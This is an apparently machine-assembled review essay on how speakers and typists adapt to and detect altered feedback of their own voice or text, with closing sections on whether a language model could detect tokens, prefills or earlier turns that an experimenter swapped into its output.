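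Delay weakened learning in both studies, but the results differ on whether a delay of 100 milliseconds eliminates it. Mitsuya and colleagues suggest that tolerance for delay depends on the type of error. The earlier study may also have failed to detect a small effect. The steady decline matters more for theory, because it is evidence against a fixed time limit after which the brain ignores the sound. Mitsuya and colleagues propose that as the sound arrives later, speakers rely more on the feel of the movement, which is neither delayed nor altered. In the equation above, a would fall relative to b, and the command would settle closer to baseline.

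### Errors with an outside cause

Another explanation for the effect of delay is that speakers learn only from errors they attribute to themselves. If faulty headphones make a speaker's voice sound wrong, changing their articulation to compensate will make them sound wrong to everyone else. It would therefore make sense for speakers to ignore errors with an outside cause, and late or very large errors are more likely to have one.

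A graded version of this idea multiplies the error by p, the speaker's estimate of the probability that they caused the error. If p is 0.9 for a shift of 50 cents and 0.45 for a shift of 100, both shifts leave 45 cents to learn from. Learning would then level off as shifts grow, or decrease if p fell fast enough.

Alemi, Lehmann and Deroche (2020), in *Adaptation to pitch-altered feedback is independent of one's own voice pitch sensitivity*, cite an experiment by Korzyukov and colleagues in which speakers stopped treating the voice as their own and responded less once pitch shifts exceeded 250 to 300 cents. Alemi and colleagues reasoned that this limit might differ between people. A voice shifted by 100 cents might sound like someone else's to a person with a fine sense of pitch, while a person with a poor sense of pitch might not notice the shift.

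They tested 59 adults, first with a shift of 100 cents and later with a shift equal to the smallest change each person could detect in recordings of their own voice, which ranged from 7 to 295 cents. If attribution explained the differences between speakers, the personalised shifts should have produced larger and more uniform corrections. But the average correction was almost the same, at 17.8 cents for the fixed shift and 17.7 for the personalised one. The number of speakers opposing the shift rose only from 36 to 40, and nearly half of all speakers opposed it in one session and followed it in the other. Sensitivity to pitch did not predict the size of the correction in either session.

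This is evidence against a simple link between pitch sensitivity and learning, but a weaker test of attribution, because Alemi and colleagues did not measure whether speakers took the voice to be their own. Speakers can detect a change without attributing it to someone else. Even the fixed shift was well below Korzyukov's limit, so most speakers may have accepted both voices as theirs. There was also little lasting learning to explain, since the fixed shift left no aftereffect and the personalised shift left one that faded within about eight trials.

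The lip-tube experiment is also hard to explain by attribution. Speakers heard the same sequence of shifts with both tubes, so the sound gave them no more reason to blame an outside cause with the stiff tube, yet their learning levelled off sooner with it. The effect of delay doesn't clearly support attribution either. Max and Maffett note that people tend to attribute delayed consequences of their arm movements to outside causes, but people still learn from them, even at delays of five seconds. Attribution may well affect how much speakers learn, but the claim that they learn only from errors they consider their own is too strong.

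### The counterpart in a language model

A deployed language model has no equivalent of the prepared command m. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into predictions, and these normally stay fixed during a conversation. Altered words early in a reply can therefore affect what the model writes later only through the text in its context, including the activations computed from that text.

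Such an influence could still look like adaptation. Suppose an experimenter replaces "large" with "big" twenty times and then stops. The model might then avoid "big", or it might pick up the pattern and write "big" more often, which would be closer to following than to correction. Either effect could build up over the swaps and continue after the last one, so an aftereffect alone would not show that the model had changed.

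If the experimenter deletes the altered passage, everything the model wrote after it and all the activations computed from either, the model's probabilities should return to baseline, apart from tiny numerical differences. Speakers cannot be reset in this way. Houde and Jordan's students still showed traces of their learning a month later, and *Sensory basis of speech motor learning and memory* (2026) cites earlier work in which speakers retained a similar amount after 8 hours and after 24. If an effect in a model did survive the deletion, the likely causes would be text the experimenter had missed, such as notes that some chatbots save between conversations, or further training on the altered replies.

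## Detection thresholds and correction without awareness

When speakers hear their own voice altered as they talk, they often correct for the change and then say they heard nothing unusual. They may have missed the change, or half-heard it and not mentioned it. To tell which, researchers have to measure how small a change a speaker can detect and how readily that speaker reports a change when unsure.

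### Measuring what a speaker can detect

An experimenter alters the voice by a different amount on each trial and asks whether it changed. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against the size of the shift gives a psychometric curve, which usually rises from a low level for tiny shifts to nearly 100 per cent for large ones. The detection threshold is the shift at which the curve reaches a chosen level, often 75 per cent.

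The experimenter also needs trials with no alteration, known as catch trials. Voices vary on their own, so a speaker can honestly report a change that the computer didn't make. A "yes" on an altered trial is a hit, and a "yes" on a catch trial is a false alarm.

Signal detection theory separates how well people detect a change from how willing they are to say so. It assumes that each trial gives the speaker some evidence of a change, that the amount varies randomly, and that the speaker says "yes" when the evidence passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion. An alteration raises the evidence on average. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the size of that rise in standard deviations:

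d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the speaker can't tell altered trials from unaltered ones.

Suppose two speakers each complete 100 trials with a 20-cent shift and 100 catch trials. The bold speaker says "yes" to 69 of the shifts and 31 of the catch trials, so d′ is 0.50 − (−0.50), or 1.0. The cautious speaker says "yes" to 31 of the shifts and 7 of the catch trials, so d′ is −0.50 − (−1.48), or 0.98. Their sensitivity is nearly the same, but the cautious speaker says "no" to 69 of the 100 shifts.

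Caution also raises the measured threshold. If d′ grows in proportion to the shift, the bold speaker needs a shift of about 23 cents to say "yes" 75 per cent of the time, while the cautious speaker needs more than 40. One remedy is a forced choice, in which the speaker hears two stretches of voice and has to say which one the experimenter altered, so a general reluctance to say "yes" matters much less.

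Researchers can find a threshold quickly with a staircase, making the shift smaller after each "yes" and larger after each "no". *Conscious and unconscious perception of pitch shifts in auditory feedback during vocalization* (Suchý, Behroozmand and Railo, 2025) used a 50-trial staircase while people held the vowel "oo". Thresholds for the 30 people in the final analysis averaged 23 cents and ranged from 1 to 71. A threshold of 1 cent probably reflects a readiness to say "yes" more than superb hearing, because answering "yes" on most trials drives the staircase towards zero.

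The thresholds were also unstable. Suchý and colleagues chose shifts that they expected most participants to report 60 per cent of the time. In the main experiment, participants reported 70 per cent of the shifts on average, and individual rates ranged from 16 to 95 per cent.

Thresholds also depend on whether people are speaking or listening. Alemi and colleagues found an average threshold of 47 cents when people listened to recordings of their own voices. Scheerer and Jones (2018) found that people could detect shifts of 15 cents or more while vocalising, but only the 25- and 40-cent shifts when they listened to recordings. People can therefore miss changes in a playback test that they would have heard while speaking.

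### Corrections that speakers do not report

Researchers often cite Hafke's 2008 experiment for correction without awareness. Hafke shifted the pitch trained singers heard by 9, 19, 50 or 100 cents and put their detection threshold at 26 cents. The singers corrected even the 9-cent shifts.

Suchý and colleagues object that Hafke averaged over all trials, including those on which the singers noticed the shift. Responses on a few such trials alone could produce a small average correction. But Hafke reported complete correction of 9-cent shifts, which is harder to explain this way. If singers had noticed one shift in five and corrected only those, they would have had to change their pitch by 45 cents each time to average 9.

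Scheerer and Jones found a much narrower gap in untrained speakers, who corrected pitch shifts of 10 cents and, as measured by d′, detected shifts of 15 cents. They suggested that people may attribute very small shifts to normal variation in their own voice. On this view, speakers hear the change but don't think anyone has altered their voice.

Xu, Tachibana and colleagues (2020), in *Unconscious and Distinctive Control of Vocal Pitch and Timbre*, extended the question to formants, which affect the timbre of a voice. Forty Japanese students without professional vocal experience said "a" twice in each trial, first with normal feedback and then with altered feedback. The alteration lasted for the whole vowel, so there was no sudden jump to reveal it. In one condition only the formants moved, by 50, 100 or 200 cents up or down. In the other, pitch and formants moved together by 25, 50 or 100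 cents.

After the session, Xu and colleagues played back recordings from two trials of each kind. The students said whether the second vowel differed from the first in pitch, timbre, both or neither. With the smallest shifts, 22 students heard no difference in either direction when pitch and formants had moved together, and 28 heard none when only the formants had moved.

The voices of these students had nevertheless changed. For the 22, a statistical classifier correctly identified the direction of the shift from the change in their pitch 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The evidence for formants is weaker. Among the 28, the second formant predicted the direction only 68 per cent of the time, which was barely statistically significant, and the first formant did not predict it.

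Larger shifts produced a different mismatch between what the students reported and what they corrected. When the formants rose by 200 cents and the pitch stayed the same, 19 of the 40 students said that the pitch had changed. Yet as a group, the students corrected the second formant and showed no reliable correction of pitch.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their awareness test was hard. After the experiment, the students compared recorded vowels played a second apart. None of the 40 reported a difference between two unaltered vowels, which suggests that they were also cautious about reporting one. Some of the students who did not report a shift in this test might well have noticed the same shift while speaking.

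Suchý and colleagues avoided the delay by asking after every vowel. Participants held "oo" for about four seconds, and after 1.5 seconds the pitch of their voice in the earphones rose by their individual detection threshold and stayed there. They then rated what they had heard from 0 (no change) to 3 (very confident of a change). A rating of 1 meant they might have heard something but were unsure, so people with only a faint impression did not have to choose between "yes" and "no". A third of the 300 trials were controls, split evenly between unaltered vowels and obvious 200-cent shifts.

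On average, participants' voices moved against the shift even on trials they rated 0. The response was larger when they had heard the shift, but only between about 500 and 700 milliseconds after the shift began, and the difference between ratings of 0 and 3 was just under 2 cents. This fits the division between an early involuntary response and a later one that speakers can influence. Awareness may not have caused the extra correction, because closer attention to the voice could have led to both, as Suchý and colleagues point out.

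Sorting trials by what people reported can make random drift in the voice look like correction. If the experimenter raises the pitch by 23 cents just as the voice drifts down by 10, the speaker hears a rise of only 13. The speaker is then more likely to report no change, and the accidental fall looks like a correction. Suchý and colleagues show the average correction curve for unheard trials, but their main statistical test compared unheard trials with heard ones, so it doesn't show how much of that curve is drift. However, drift should make the apparent correction larger on unheard trials than on heard ones, and in their data it was smaller.

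### Whether perception and correction share a pathway

*Nonconscious Control of Voice Intensity During Vocalization* (2009), a study of loudness, starts from an analogy with vision, where researchers distinguish a system for perceiving objects from one for guiding action. If hearing is divided similarly, the part that adjusts the voice could respond to changes that never reach the part that makes conscious judgements.

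Keough, Hawco and Jones (2013), in *Auditory-motor adaptation to frequency-altered auditory feedback occurs when participants ignore feedback*, cite work by Loui and colleagues in which people with amusia, or tone-deafness, heard two notes and sang them back. The participants sang the step in the right direction, although they were at chance when asked whether the second note was higher or lower.

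Comparisons between ordinary speakers are less clear. If judgement and correction relied on the same information, people with finer hearing should correct more. Alemi and colleagues list three earlier studies that found this link and four that did not. In one of the three, by Murray and Stepp, people with a finer sense of pitch adapted more to a lasting shift but did not respond more to a sudden one. Such a loose link can be explained without separate pathways for judgement and correction, since felt position and physical effort also limit how far a voice moves.

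### Speakers who try not to correct

*Talkers alter vowel production in response to real-time formant perturbation* (Munhall and colleagues, 2009) tested whether speakers could stop themselves from correcting for changes in how they heard their own voices. Fifty people said "head" while a computer shifted the first two formants so that they heard "had". One group knew nothing about the alteration. The researchers told a second group that their voices might sound different and that they should ignore the headphones. They explained the alteration in detail to a third group and told them not to compensate. All three groups moved their vowels against the shift by similar amounts.

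Keough and colleagues asked the same question about pitch. Fifteen trained singers, averaging about 12 years of musical training, and 15 women without vocal training sang notes to match a target. After 30 normal trials, the pitch they heard in their headphones either dropped by a semitone at once or fell by 2 cents per trial until the drop reached a semitone. In some blocks they had to correct for the shift to keep the pitch they heard on target. In others they had to ignore the headphones and sing as before, even if it sounded off.

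The instruction had no measurable effect on singers or non-singers, either in the first 1.5 seconds of the note or in its first 50 milliseconds, where any change must be learned. The corrections also reached a similar size whether the shift was gradual or sudden. Participants in the same laboratory's earlier experiments had said they were unaware of shifts that built up in such small steps. Keough and colleagues expected everyone to notice a sudden shift of a semitone, but they did not measure awareness in this experiment.

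Trained singers can, in some conditions, hold their pitch when they hear their own voice shifted. Keough and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarate and Zatorre in which the shift was two semitones and began at least a second into the note. Singers told to ignore the shift kept their pitch steady, while people without musical training still corrected for it. In a later experiment with shifts of only a quarter of a semitone, both groups had trouble ignoring the change.

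The timing of the shift may explain why the singers in Keough's own experiment failed. If the shift begins mid-note, singers have already heard themselves on pitch and can try to hold the feel of it, which they can't do if the shift is there from the start. Training may also weaken the response more generally. *Decreased Gray-Matter Volume in Insular Cortex* found that professional singers, using their speaking voices, made smaller involuntary corrections than non-singers for both large and small shifts.

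These experiments test control, which is separate from awareness. Munhall's third group knew exactly what the computer was doing and corrected their speech anyway. This result rules out one sceptical explanation of the earlier findings, that speakers notice the shift, work out what the experimenter wants and do it.

### Deliberate strategies

People who adapt to a lasting shift might be doing so partly on purpose. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (2024), a review of movement research, calls a plan explicit if people can report it or carry it out intentionally. In reaching experiments where a cursor on a screen moves at an angle to the hand, researchers can ask people where they plan to aim. The gap between that answer and the target measures the deliberate part of the correction. Researchers can also give people less time to prepare the movement, which limits deliberate planning.

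Speech is harder to study this way because few people could say how high they mean to place their tongue, whereas they can point to where they mean to reach. Researchers often try to prevent strategies instead. Ronayette and colleagues increased their formant shift in small steps, partly to keep speakers unaware of it for as long as possible, though speakers may still notice a shift that ends at 50 per cent.

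Relearning offers an indirect test of whether speakers correct their pitch deliberately. Studies of reaching have linked faster relearning to a remembered strategy, while implicit learning tends to be weaker the second time. *Adaptation response to pitch shift during speech is attenuated upon relearning* (2026) reports the weaker response in its title, which suggests that speakers were not reusing a deliberate strategy. However, Ronayette and colleagues cite earlier work in which speakers readapted faster.

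*Online Adaptation to Altered Auditory Feedback Is Predicted by Auditory Acuity* (2018) also found that general executive control, the capacity for planning and self-restraint, did not predict how much speakers adapted. Keough's results also suggest that strategy plays only a small part in these tasks. Singers can raise a note at will, so the instruction to compensate should have produced a larger correction if strategy mattered much. Still, someone who hears an obvious, lasting change in pitch could surely choose to sing higher.

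### What a denial leaves open

The reliability of a speaker's claim to have noticed no change depends a good deal on when the experimenter asks. Speakers who fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session may have forgotten a change they noticed an hour earlier, especially if they took it for a crack in the voice or a fault in the headphones. Asking after every trial reduces forgetting, but it also makes people listen for changes they might otherwise have missed.

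The speaker's criterion is a problem whenever reports are collected. The cautious speaker in the example above denied 69 of 100 shifts despite a d′ of about 1. A researcher who classed those 69 trials as unconscious would include many in which the speaker had useful evidence of a change. The four-point scale that Suchý and colleagues used helps, but each participant must still decide how faint an impression counts as nothing. Suchý and colleagues suggest that a forced choice would measure thresholds more precisely.

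The wording of the question also matters. A person who heard a change but thought they had caused it might answer yes to "Did your voice sound different?" and no to "Did someone alter your voice?" Suchý and colleagues told participants to judge the sound in the earphones, not how they thought they had sung. Even so, participants had to decide whether they or the computer had caused a small rise.

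Averaging can also make correction seem more sensitive than perception, even when both use equally noisy information. Researchers find a correction of a few cents by combining many trials, whereas a speaker has to answer after hearing just one. To show that speakers could not perceive a shift, researchers would have to find a d′ of zero for a shift that speakers still correct, which takes a lot of data. With 100 altered and 100 catch trials, and "yes" answers on about half of each, the margin of error on d′ is roughly ±0.35, so the speaker might still detect the shift slightly better than chance.

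None of these objections undermines the more modest conclusion that people can correct a shift without being able to report it. Speakers in Suchý's experiment corrected shifts that, seconds later, they denied hearing, and this is true even if they dimly perceived them. Being able to report a shift does not guarantee correction either, since Zarate and Zatorre's singers could ignore a two-semitone shift that anyone would hear.

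It can also be hard to find evidence that the brain registered a shift, even when the voice corrects for it. Suchý and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp and saw clear responses to the shifts that participants had heard, but none on trials rated 0. Participants' voices still moved on average in those trials, so unless that movement was only drift, the brain had registered the shift in a way the electrodes didn't pick up.

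## Exchanged words and letters: when people accept output they did not produce

Shifting a speaker's pitch or vowels changes how a word sounds, whereas swapping a language model's token usually changes the word itself. The closest human counterparts are experiments in which people say one word and hear another, or type one thing and see another on the screen. Many people accept the altered version as their own.

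### Saying "grey" and hearing "green"

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, used the Stroop test, in which participants see colour names in coloured letters and have to name the colour of the letters. If the word "green" appears in grey, the correct answer is "grey". The test let the researchers predict what people would say and when. It also made a wrong answer believable, because anyone can read out the word by mistake.

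The participants, mostly students at Lund University in Sweden, named the colours of 250 words in about ten minutes. They wore sound-isolating earmuffs that played their voices back 8 to 10 decibels louder than normal. An experimenter in a hidden room recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). On a later trial, just before a participant said one of these words, the experimenter armed a trigger. The participant's voice then set off the recording of the other word, while the program blocked the word they were saying.

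Lind and colleagues planned four exchanges for each person. The question "What did you say?" appeared on the screen after each exchange and after four unaltered trials. On the unaltered trials, participants repeated what they had said 99.4 per cent of the time.

In an interview afterwards, the experimenter first asked participants what they thought of the test, and at the end explained the trick and asked if they had noticed it. Lind and colleagues counted an exchange as detected if the participant mentioned anything odd about it at any point, even after the explanation. Some participants who mentioned it only after the explanation probably hadn't noticed it when it happened, so this criterion is more likely to overstate detection than understate it.

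Technical problems reduced the sample from 83 people to 78. The researchers had planned 312 exchanges for these 78 people, but lost 28 because there was no usable recording or the participant named the wrong colour. They also dropped the 129 exchanges that came after a participant's first detection, since by then the participant knew to listen for them, which left 155 exchanges.

Detection depended heavily on timing. Before the experiment, Lind and colleagues had chosen 5 to 20 milliseconds as the ideal delay between the spoken word and the inserted one. Participants detected 32 per cent of the 92 exchanges within this window, and they were certain about only a few of those. The published counts imply that they detected 35 of the 63 exchanges outside it, or 56 per cent. Some of those 63 came too early because a lip smack had set off the recording.

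Participants missed 91 exchanges. In 35 cases they answered the question with the inserted word. In 15 they corrected themselves unprompted, for example by saying "I mean grey". In another 27 they answered with the word they had really said, but explained in the interview that they had been correcting a mistake. Lind and colleagues conclude that participants believed they had said the inserted word in these 77 cases, or 85 per cent of the missed exchanges. The remaining 14 were unclear.

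The 27 cases that depend on the interview are the weakest evidence, because participants were explaining their answers afterwards. Without them, the share falls to 55 per cent. The 85 per cent figure also leaves out exchanges that participants detected. Participants both missed and accepted 57 of all 92 well-timed exchanges, or 62 per cent.

### The argument for an inferential account

In their companion theory paper, Lind and colleagues set this result against the comparator account. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

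1. On the comparator account, speakers know what they mean to say before they say it, and they compare what they hear with that intention.
2. A match makes the speech feel like their own, while a large mismatch leads them to attribute it to someone or something else.
3. Hearing "green" after saying "grey" is a large mismatch, because the word has a different meaning and is the wrong answer.
4. Speakers should therefore notice that the word came from outside.
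5. Most of the time they did not notice, and they usually believed they had said it.
6. So the comparison alone does not settle who said a word. Speakers infer it from several kinds of evidence, including the sound of their own voice and what would be plausible in the situation.

Lind and colleagues go further and argue that speakers often don't know exactly what they mean until they hear themselves say it. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed that many specialised processes in the brain compete to shape an utterance, with no central planner composing the message beforehand. On his account, the content becomes definite only as the person speaks.

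The experiment supports the claim about authorship much better than the claim about vague intentions. A participant who says "I mean grey" seems to know exactly what they were trying to say. They may have worked it out from the colour they had just seen, but they still compared the word they heard with the right answer and found it wrong. Their mistake was to think they had said the wrong word themselves.

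Levelt's theory of monitoring by listening would predict the same repair from anyone who heard the wrong word. But the theory also includes an internal channel through which speakers can check a word before saying it. Participants should have known through that channel that they had the right word. Lind and colleagues suggest that either the channel doesn't operate while people speak aloud or hearing can override it.

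It may also be reasonable for a speaker to accept the wrong word. Lind and colleagues liken their account to Bayesian models, in which people weigh several sources of evidence. Their participants made errors on about 2 per cent of ordinary Stroop trials. Suppose a participant thinks the chance that someone is tampering with the headphones on a given trial is 1 in 10,000. When the participant hears the wrong word, a slip of the tongue starts out 200 times as likely as tampering. The feel of the mouth and the sound carried through the skull both suggest that the participant said the right word, but together they would have to favour tampering by more than 200 to 1 to make it the more likely explanation.

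After catching one exchange, the same participant might put the chance of tampering at 1 in 50, and even weak evidence from the mouth could then convince them that another exchange had occurred. In this example, the comparison between intended and actual speech works equally well before and after the discovery, and only the participant's explanation of the mismatch changes. A comparator and an inferential process can therefore both be involved, with the inference using the result of the comparison as one of several pieces of evidence.

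### The dispute over the exchange experiment

In 2015, a group at University College London published a commentary that challenged the result on three grounds. First, they argued that hearing could hardly be the main way people learn what they have said, because by their count participants had detected about 73 per cent of the exchanges.

The critics' 27 per cent matches the 77 accepted exchanges out of all 284 successful ones. If they calculated it that way, they counted the 14 unclear cases as detected, along with every exchange after a participant's first detection. Lind's group replied that both accounts predict detection once people have been alerted, so those later trials can't distinguish between them. They added that the detection rate would be 38 per cent if they used only each participant's first exchange.

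The 38 per cent is probably the fairest single figure, because it gives each person equal weight and was measured before anyone had caught an exchange. But the critics raise a fair point about how long the deception lasted. Each participant could contribute only one detection to the 155 trials, so the 64 detections came from 64 different people. Although people often missed a single exchange, about four in five had noticed something, or said they had, by the end of the experiment.

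The critics also argued that the Stroop test takes up attention that speakers would normally use for monitoring. They cited evidence that people repair fewer of their own errors when doing two tasks at once. Lind's group argued instead that the test makes monitoring unnaturally easy, because participants are trying hard to avoid mistakes, have just seen the right answer, and can infer from a long run of correct responses that an error is unlikely.

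Neither side tested whether attention matters. Participants may have known the right answer very well and still had little attention left for how the word sounded. Using the same exchanged words in an easier and a harder task would test this. In their review of theories, *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) conclude that the experiment does not rule out monitoring by listening, because of the critics' points about detection and mental load.

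The critics' remaining objection was that a recording played through headphones differs from the voice people normally hear as they speak, and that participants could still feel and hear their real speech through the skull. The inserted word might simply have distracted them. People sometimes confuse speech they are trying to ignore with speech they are attending to, so a stranger saying "green" might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

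Lind's group answered that a more realistic voice would have fooled even more people, and that under the inferential account any sufficiently plausible voice can help speakers decide what they said. This defends the inferential account but weakens the claim that people use feedback from their own voice in particular. If a stranger's voice would work just as well, the experiment shows how people reconstruct what they said from whatever they hear.

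### Strangers' voices and altered voices

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*, Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) had women say "day" or "too" and hear another woman say the same word at almost the same moment. The 62 participants included in the analysis generally gave low ratings for "my voice", but they tended to agree that they were hearing a modified version of their own voice. Similarity between the voices does not explain this, because ten people in a pilot study distinguished recordings of themselves from the stranger's without error.

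The researchers then made the stranger say "page" or "test" instead for five trials in a row. Participants stopped agreeing that the voice was a version of their own, and the impression only partly recovered over the next 85 trials, when the words matched again. Participants in the Stroop test may have been easier to fool because they could well have said "green", whereas nobody choosing between "day" and "too" would expect to say "page". Lind's group makes a similar prediction for someone who names a picture of a cat and hears "mat".

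Most of Zheng's participants also moved their own pitch towards the stranger's, and they kept doing so after they had stopped accepting the voice as theirs. The way people adjust their voice therefore does not always depend on whose voice they think they hear.

This matters for a later test of the two accounts by a team that included Lind. In *Speaking with an alien voice*, Franken, Hartsuiker and colleagues (2020) asked 36 Dutch speakers to hold a vowel while the pitch of their voice in their headphones briefly jumped by 100 or 400 cents. In one part, the voice was also raised by 500 cents throughout, so it no longer sounded like the speaker. If speakers correct only a voice they accept as their own, they should have responded less to the jumps in this voice. They still corrected for the jumps, which Franken and colleagues take as a sign that they still felt in control of the voice.

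That inference depends on the link between correction and authorship, which Zheng's result weakens. Keough's singers corrected for a shifted voice even when told to ignore it, which also suggests that the voice can respond whatever the speaker believes about it. Franken and colleagues discuss a modified comparator that could explain their finding. In this version, speakers track whether the sound changes in step with their predictions, even if it never matches them exactly. Neither experiment repeats the exchange of one plausible word for another, and there does not seem to be a published replication of that exchange.

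### Typists who trust the screen

Logan and Crump ran a similar experiment with skilled typists in 2010, but altered the output in both directions. Their program sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word and sometimes silently corrected a real error before it reached the screen. They recorded what typists said about their errors and how fast they typed. People usually slow down briefly after a typing mistake, so typing speed gives a sign of error detection that doesn't depend on asking them.

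*Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, a study based on typists' own accounts of how they work, summarises the results. Typists reported errors that the program had inserted and did not report errors that it had corrected, but they slowed down only after errors they had made themselves.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | What the typist reported | Typing afterwards |
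|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No error | Normal speed |
| Error | Error | Error | Slower |
| Correct word | Inserted error | Error | Normal speed |
| Error | Corrected word | No error | Slower |

The typists' reports matched what appeared on the screen, but their typing speed depended on what their fingers had actually done. To explain this, Logan and Crump proposed that typing involves two loops. The outer loop chooses each word and checks the result on the screen. The inner loop turns the word into keystrokes and checks those, probably by feel.

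A single monitor with different thresholds for slowing down and for reporting could not produce this pattern. If one error signal drove both responses, it would have to be stronger for inserted errors, because typists reported those but not the corrected ones. It would also have to be stronger for corrected errors, because typists slowed down after those but not after the inserted ones. Both can't be true, so the two responses must depend at least partly on different information.

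Later work from Logan's laboratory supports this division. When typists could not see their letters on the screen, they judged their errors less accurately but slowed down just as much after making them. In *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, typists likewise said they used the screen more than anything else to find mistakes.

The slowing may not prove that there is a monitor. A typist who hesitates between two keys could hit the wrong one, and if the hesitation lasted into the next keystroke, they would slow down without having detected the error. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, found that the wrong keystroke was already slower than the ones before it, at about 235 milliseconds compared with 172. But in theories that base monitoring on competition between responses, that hesitation would be the error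 signal. Either way, the slowing reflects something about the action that the finished text doesn't contain.

It is harder to say how strongly the typists believed the screen. Logan and Crump first asked them whether they had noticed anything about the kind of errors they made, and then whether the computer might have typed words correctly after they had made a mistake. According to National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing*, the vast majority took credit for the corrected words and accepted the inserted errors as theirs, but only about 20 per cent noticed nothing unusual even when asked directly. The direct question nearly reveals the answer, so some of the others may have become suspicious only when they heard it. Others may have sensed that something was wrong with the program but been unable to say which words it had changed.

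### Corrections that typists deny making

Typists' reports can also be wrong when nobody has altered the screen. Pinet and Nozari had people type dictated words of seven or eight letters in under two seconds and then say whether they had made an error. The instructions stressed that corrected errors still counted. Participants made nearly 15,000 errors across two studies. In the first study, they used the backspace key to change a letter in 900 of the words with errors, but reported no error in 19 per cent of these cases. In the second, they used it to change a letter in 3,817 of the words with errors, and reported no error in 10 per cent.

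In the second study, when participants had used the backspace key but denied making an error, Pinet and Nozari also asked whether they had tried to correct one. Participants still said no in 61 per cent of these cases.

Participants might have noticed their corrections and then forgotten them. People usually remember the beginning and end of a sequence best, so participants should have forgotten corrections in the middle of a word most often, but Pinet and Nozari found no such pattern. Unreported corrections were also slightly faster than reported ones, and participants failed to report 23 per cent of successful corrections, compared with 11 per cent of unsuccessful attempts.

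A correct word on the screen may make typists forget the error, as it seems to in Logan and Crump's experiment. Pinet and Nozari prefer the explanation that typists finish an obvious correction before they have time to pay attention to it. Some of the denials may just be careless answers, though, since participants in the second study also claimed to have corrected errors on 825 trials on which they never touched the backspace key.

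### What each experiment implies for the two accounts

The typing results favour a comparator account of the action itself. When the program silently corrects a word, someone reading the screen cannot tell that the typist made an error, but the typist still slows down. This meets the narrow definition of self-monitoring, provided the slowing is a response to the error. The inferential account, however, fits typists' reports better. Typists seem to decide who made an error largely by looking at the text, which is normally reliable because word processors rarely introduce errors.

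The word-exchange experiment measured only what speakers said about their words. Lind and colleagues write that participants ignored the alarm from lower-level mechanisms, but they did not measure any such alarm. Speakers who accepted "green" might have hesitated slightly on the next word, shown a response in the auditory cortex, or registered nothing. If they registered the mismatch and then attributed it to their own slip, the comparison worked and only their explanation was wrong. If they registered nothing, the result is much stronger evidence against the comparator account.

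The experiment also tested only the spoken equivalent of an inserted typing error, in which speakers gave a correct answer but heard a wrong one. To complete the comparison with typing, researchers would have to replace a speaker's real slip with the right word and measure how quickly the speaker names the next colour. If speakers slowed down after a slip they never heard, the delay could not come from listening to the altered voice.

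## What a language model could in principle detect in its own text

The feel of the keys probably let Logan and Crump's typists register errors that the screen had hidden, but a language model has nothing similar. Its only evidence about a past choice is the text and the internal activations it computed from that text, which limits what even a very capable model could detect.

### Four places to change the text

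The smallest change is a swap of a single token. Cetoli took the replacements from a list of 100 random words.

A prefill can supply the opening of an answer, or it can put a wrong number into a chain of thought, where the model goes on to use that number in a calculation. Some companies don't let outsiders write in their models' reasoning, so for those models Wang and colleagues put imitation reasoning at the start of the visible reply.

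The largest change is an invented earlier turn. If a model consistently chose indie games over blockbusters, Wang and colleagues could insert a complete answer favouring blockbusters, followed by a user message asking for one final choice.

Swapping one token and inserting an opening leave different evidence. When an experimenter swaps one token, the model wrote all the text before it, so the swap doesn't affect the network's prediction for that position. In an inserted opening, this is true only of the first token. The prediction for the second token is already based on the first, and once an answer has begun "Blockbuster games offer an", the next words may be easy to predict. A long insertion gives a monitor more tokens to examine, but most of the mismatch with the model's predictions may occur in the first few.

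### Writing a passage and reading it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for that token's position. Through a mechanism called attention, a layer can also use information from other positions. In a causal transformer, the standard kind for generating text, it can use only earlier ones. The hidden state at position t therefore depends only on tokens 1 to t, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes:

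hₜ = F(x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

Training fixes the function F, and nothing in the formula represents who chose a token. Suppose a model answers a question with "The largest city is Sydney", and a researcher later pastes those words into the model's turn after the same question. The tokens are the same, so the hidden states and the predictions for what comes next are also the same.

A passage produces the same states only if the text before it is also identical. That text includes the tokens that mark whose turn it is, so the same sentence in the user's turn produces different states. Deleting earlier text also changes the states. If a chat program removes a model's reasoning before the next turn, the model rereads its answer without the steps that made the answer likely, and may give its own words a low probability.

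The network keeps no separate record of having chosen a token. If an experimenter replaces "large" with "big", the only trace of "large" is the probability the network had already given it.

The swap changes the hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all possible settings of a network's weights, two different tokens after the same text produce different states. But the state after "big" is the same as if the model had chosen "big" itself. The model could instead detect the swap from a mismatch between the new token and the prediction it made just before.

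Most readers don't have that prediction, but anyone with a copy of the network can compute it by feeding in the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition of introspection that allows for this. Under it, a model introspects if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. A model that had kept its earlier prediction could meet this standard, because an outsider would have to compute the prediction again.

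### Cached keys and values

The network does keep much of its earlier work. At each layer, it multiplies the hidden state by two learned matrices, as *InfoFlow KV* (2026) sets out:

kₜ = W_K hₜ and vₜ = W_V hₜ

The key, kₜ, determines how strongly later positions attend to position t, and the value, vₜ, is the information they receive from it. The program stores both in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes this cache as the model's memory. The network takes the cache and one token, and returns a longer cache and a new prediction.

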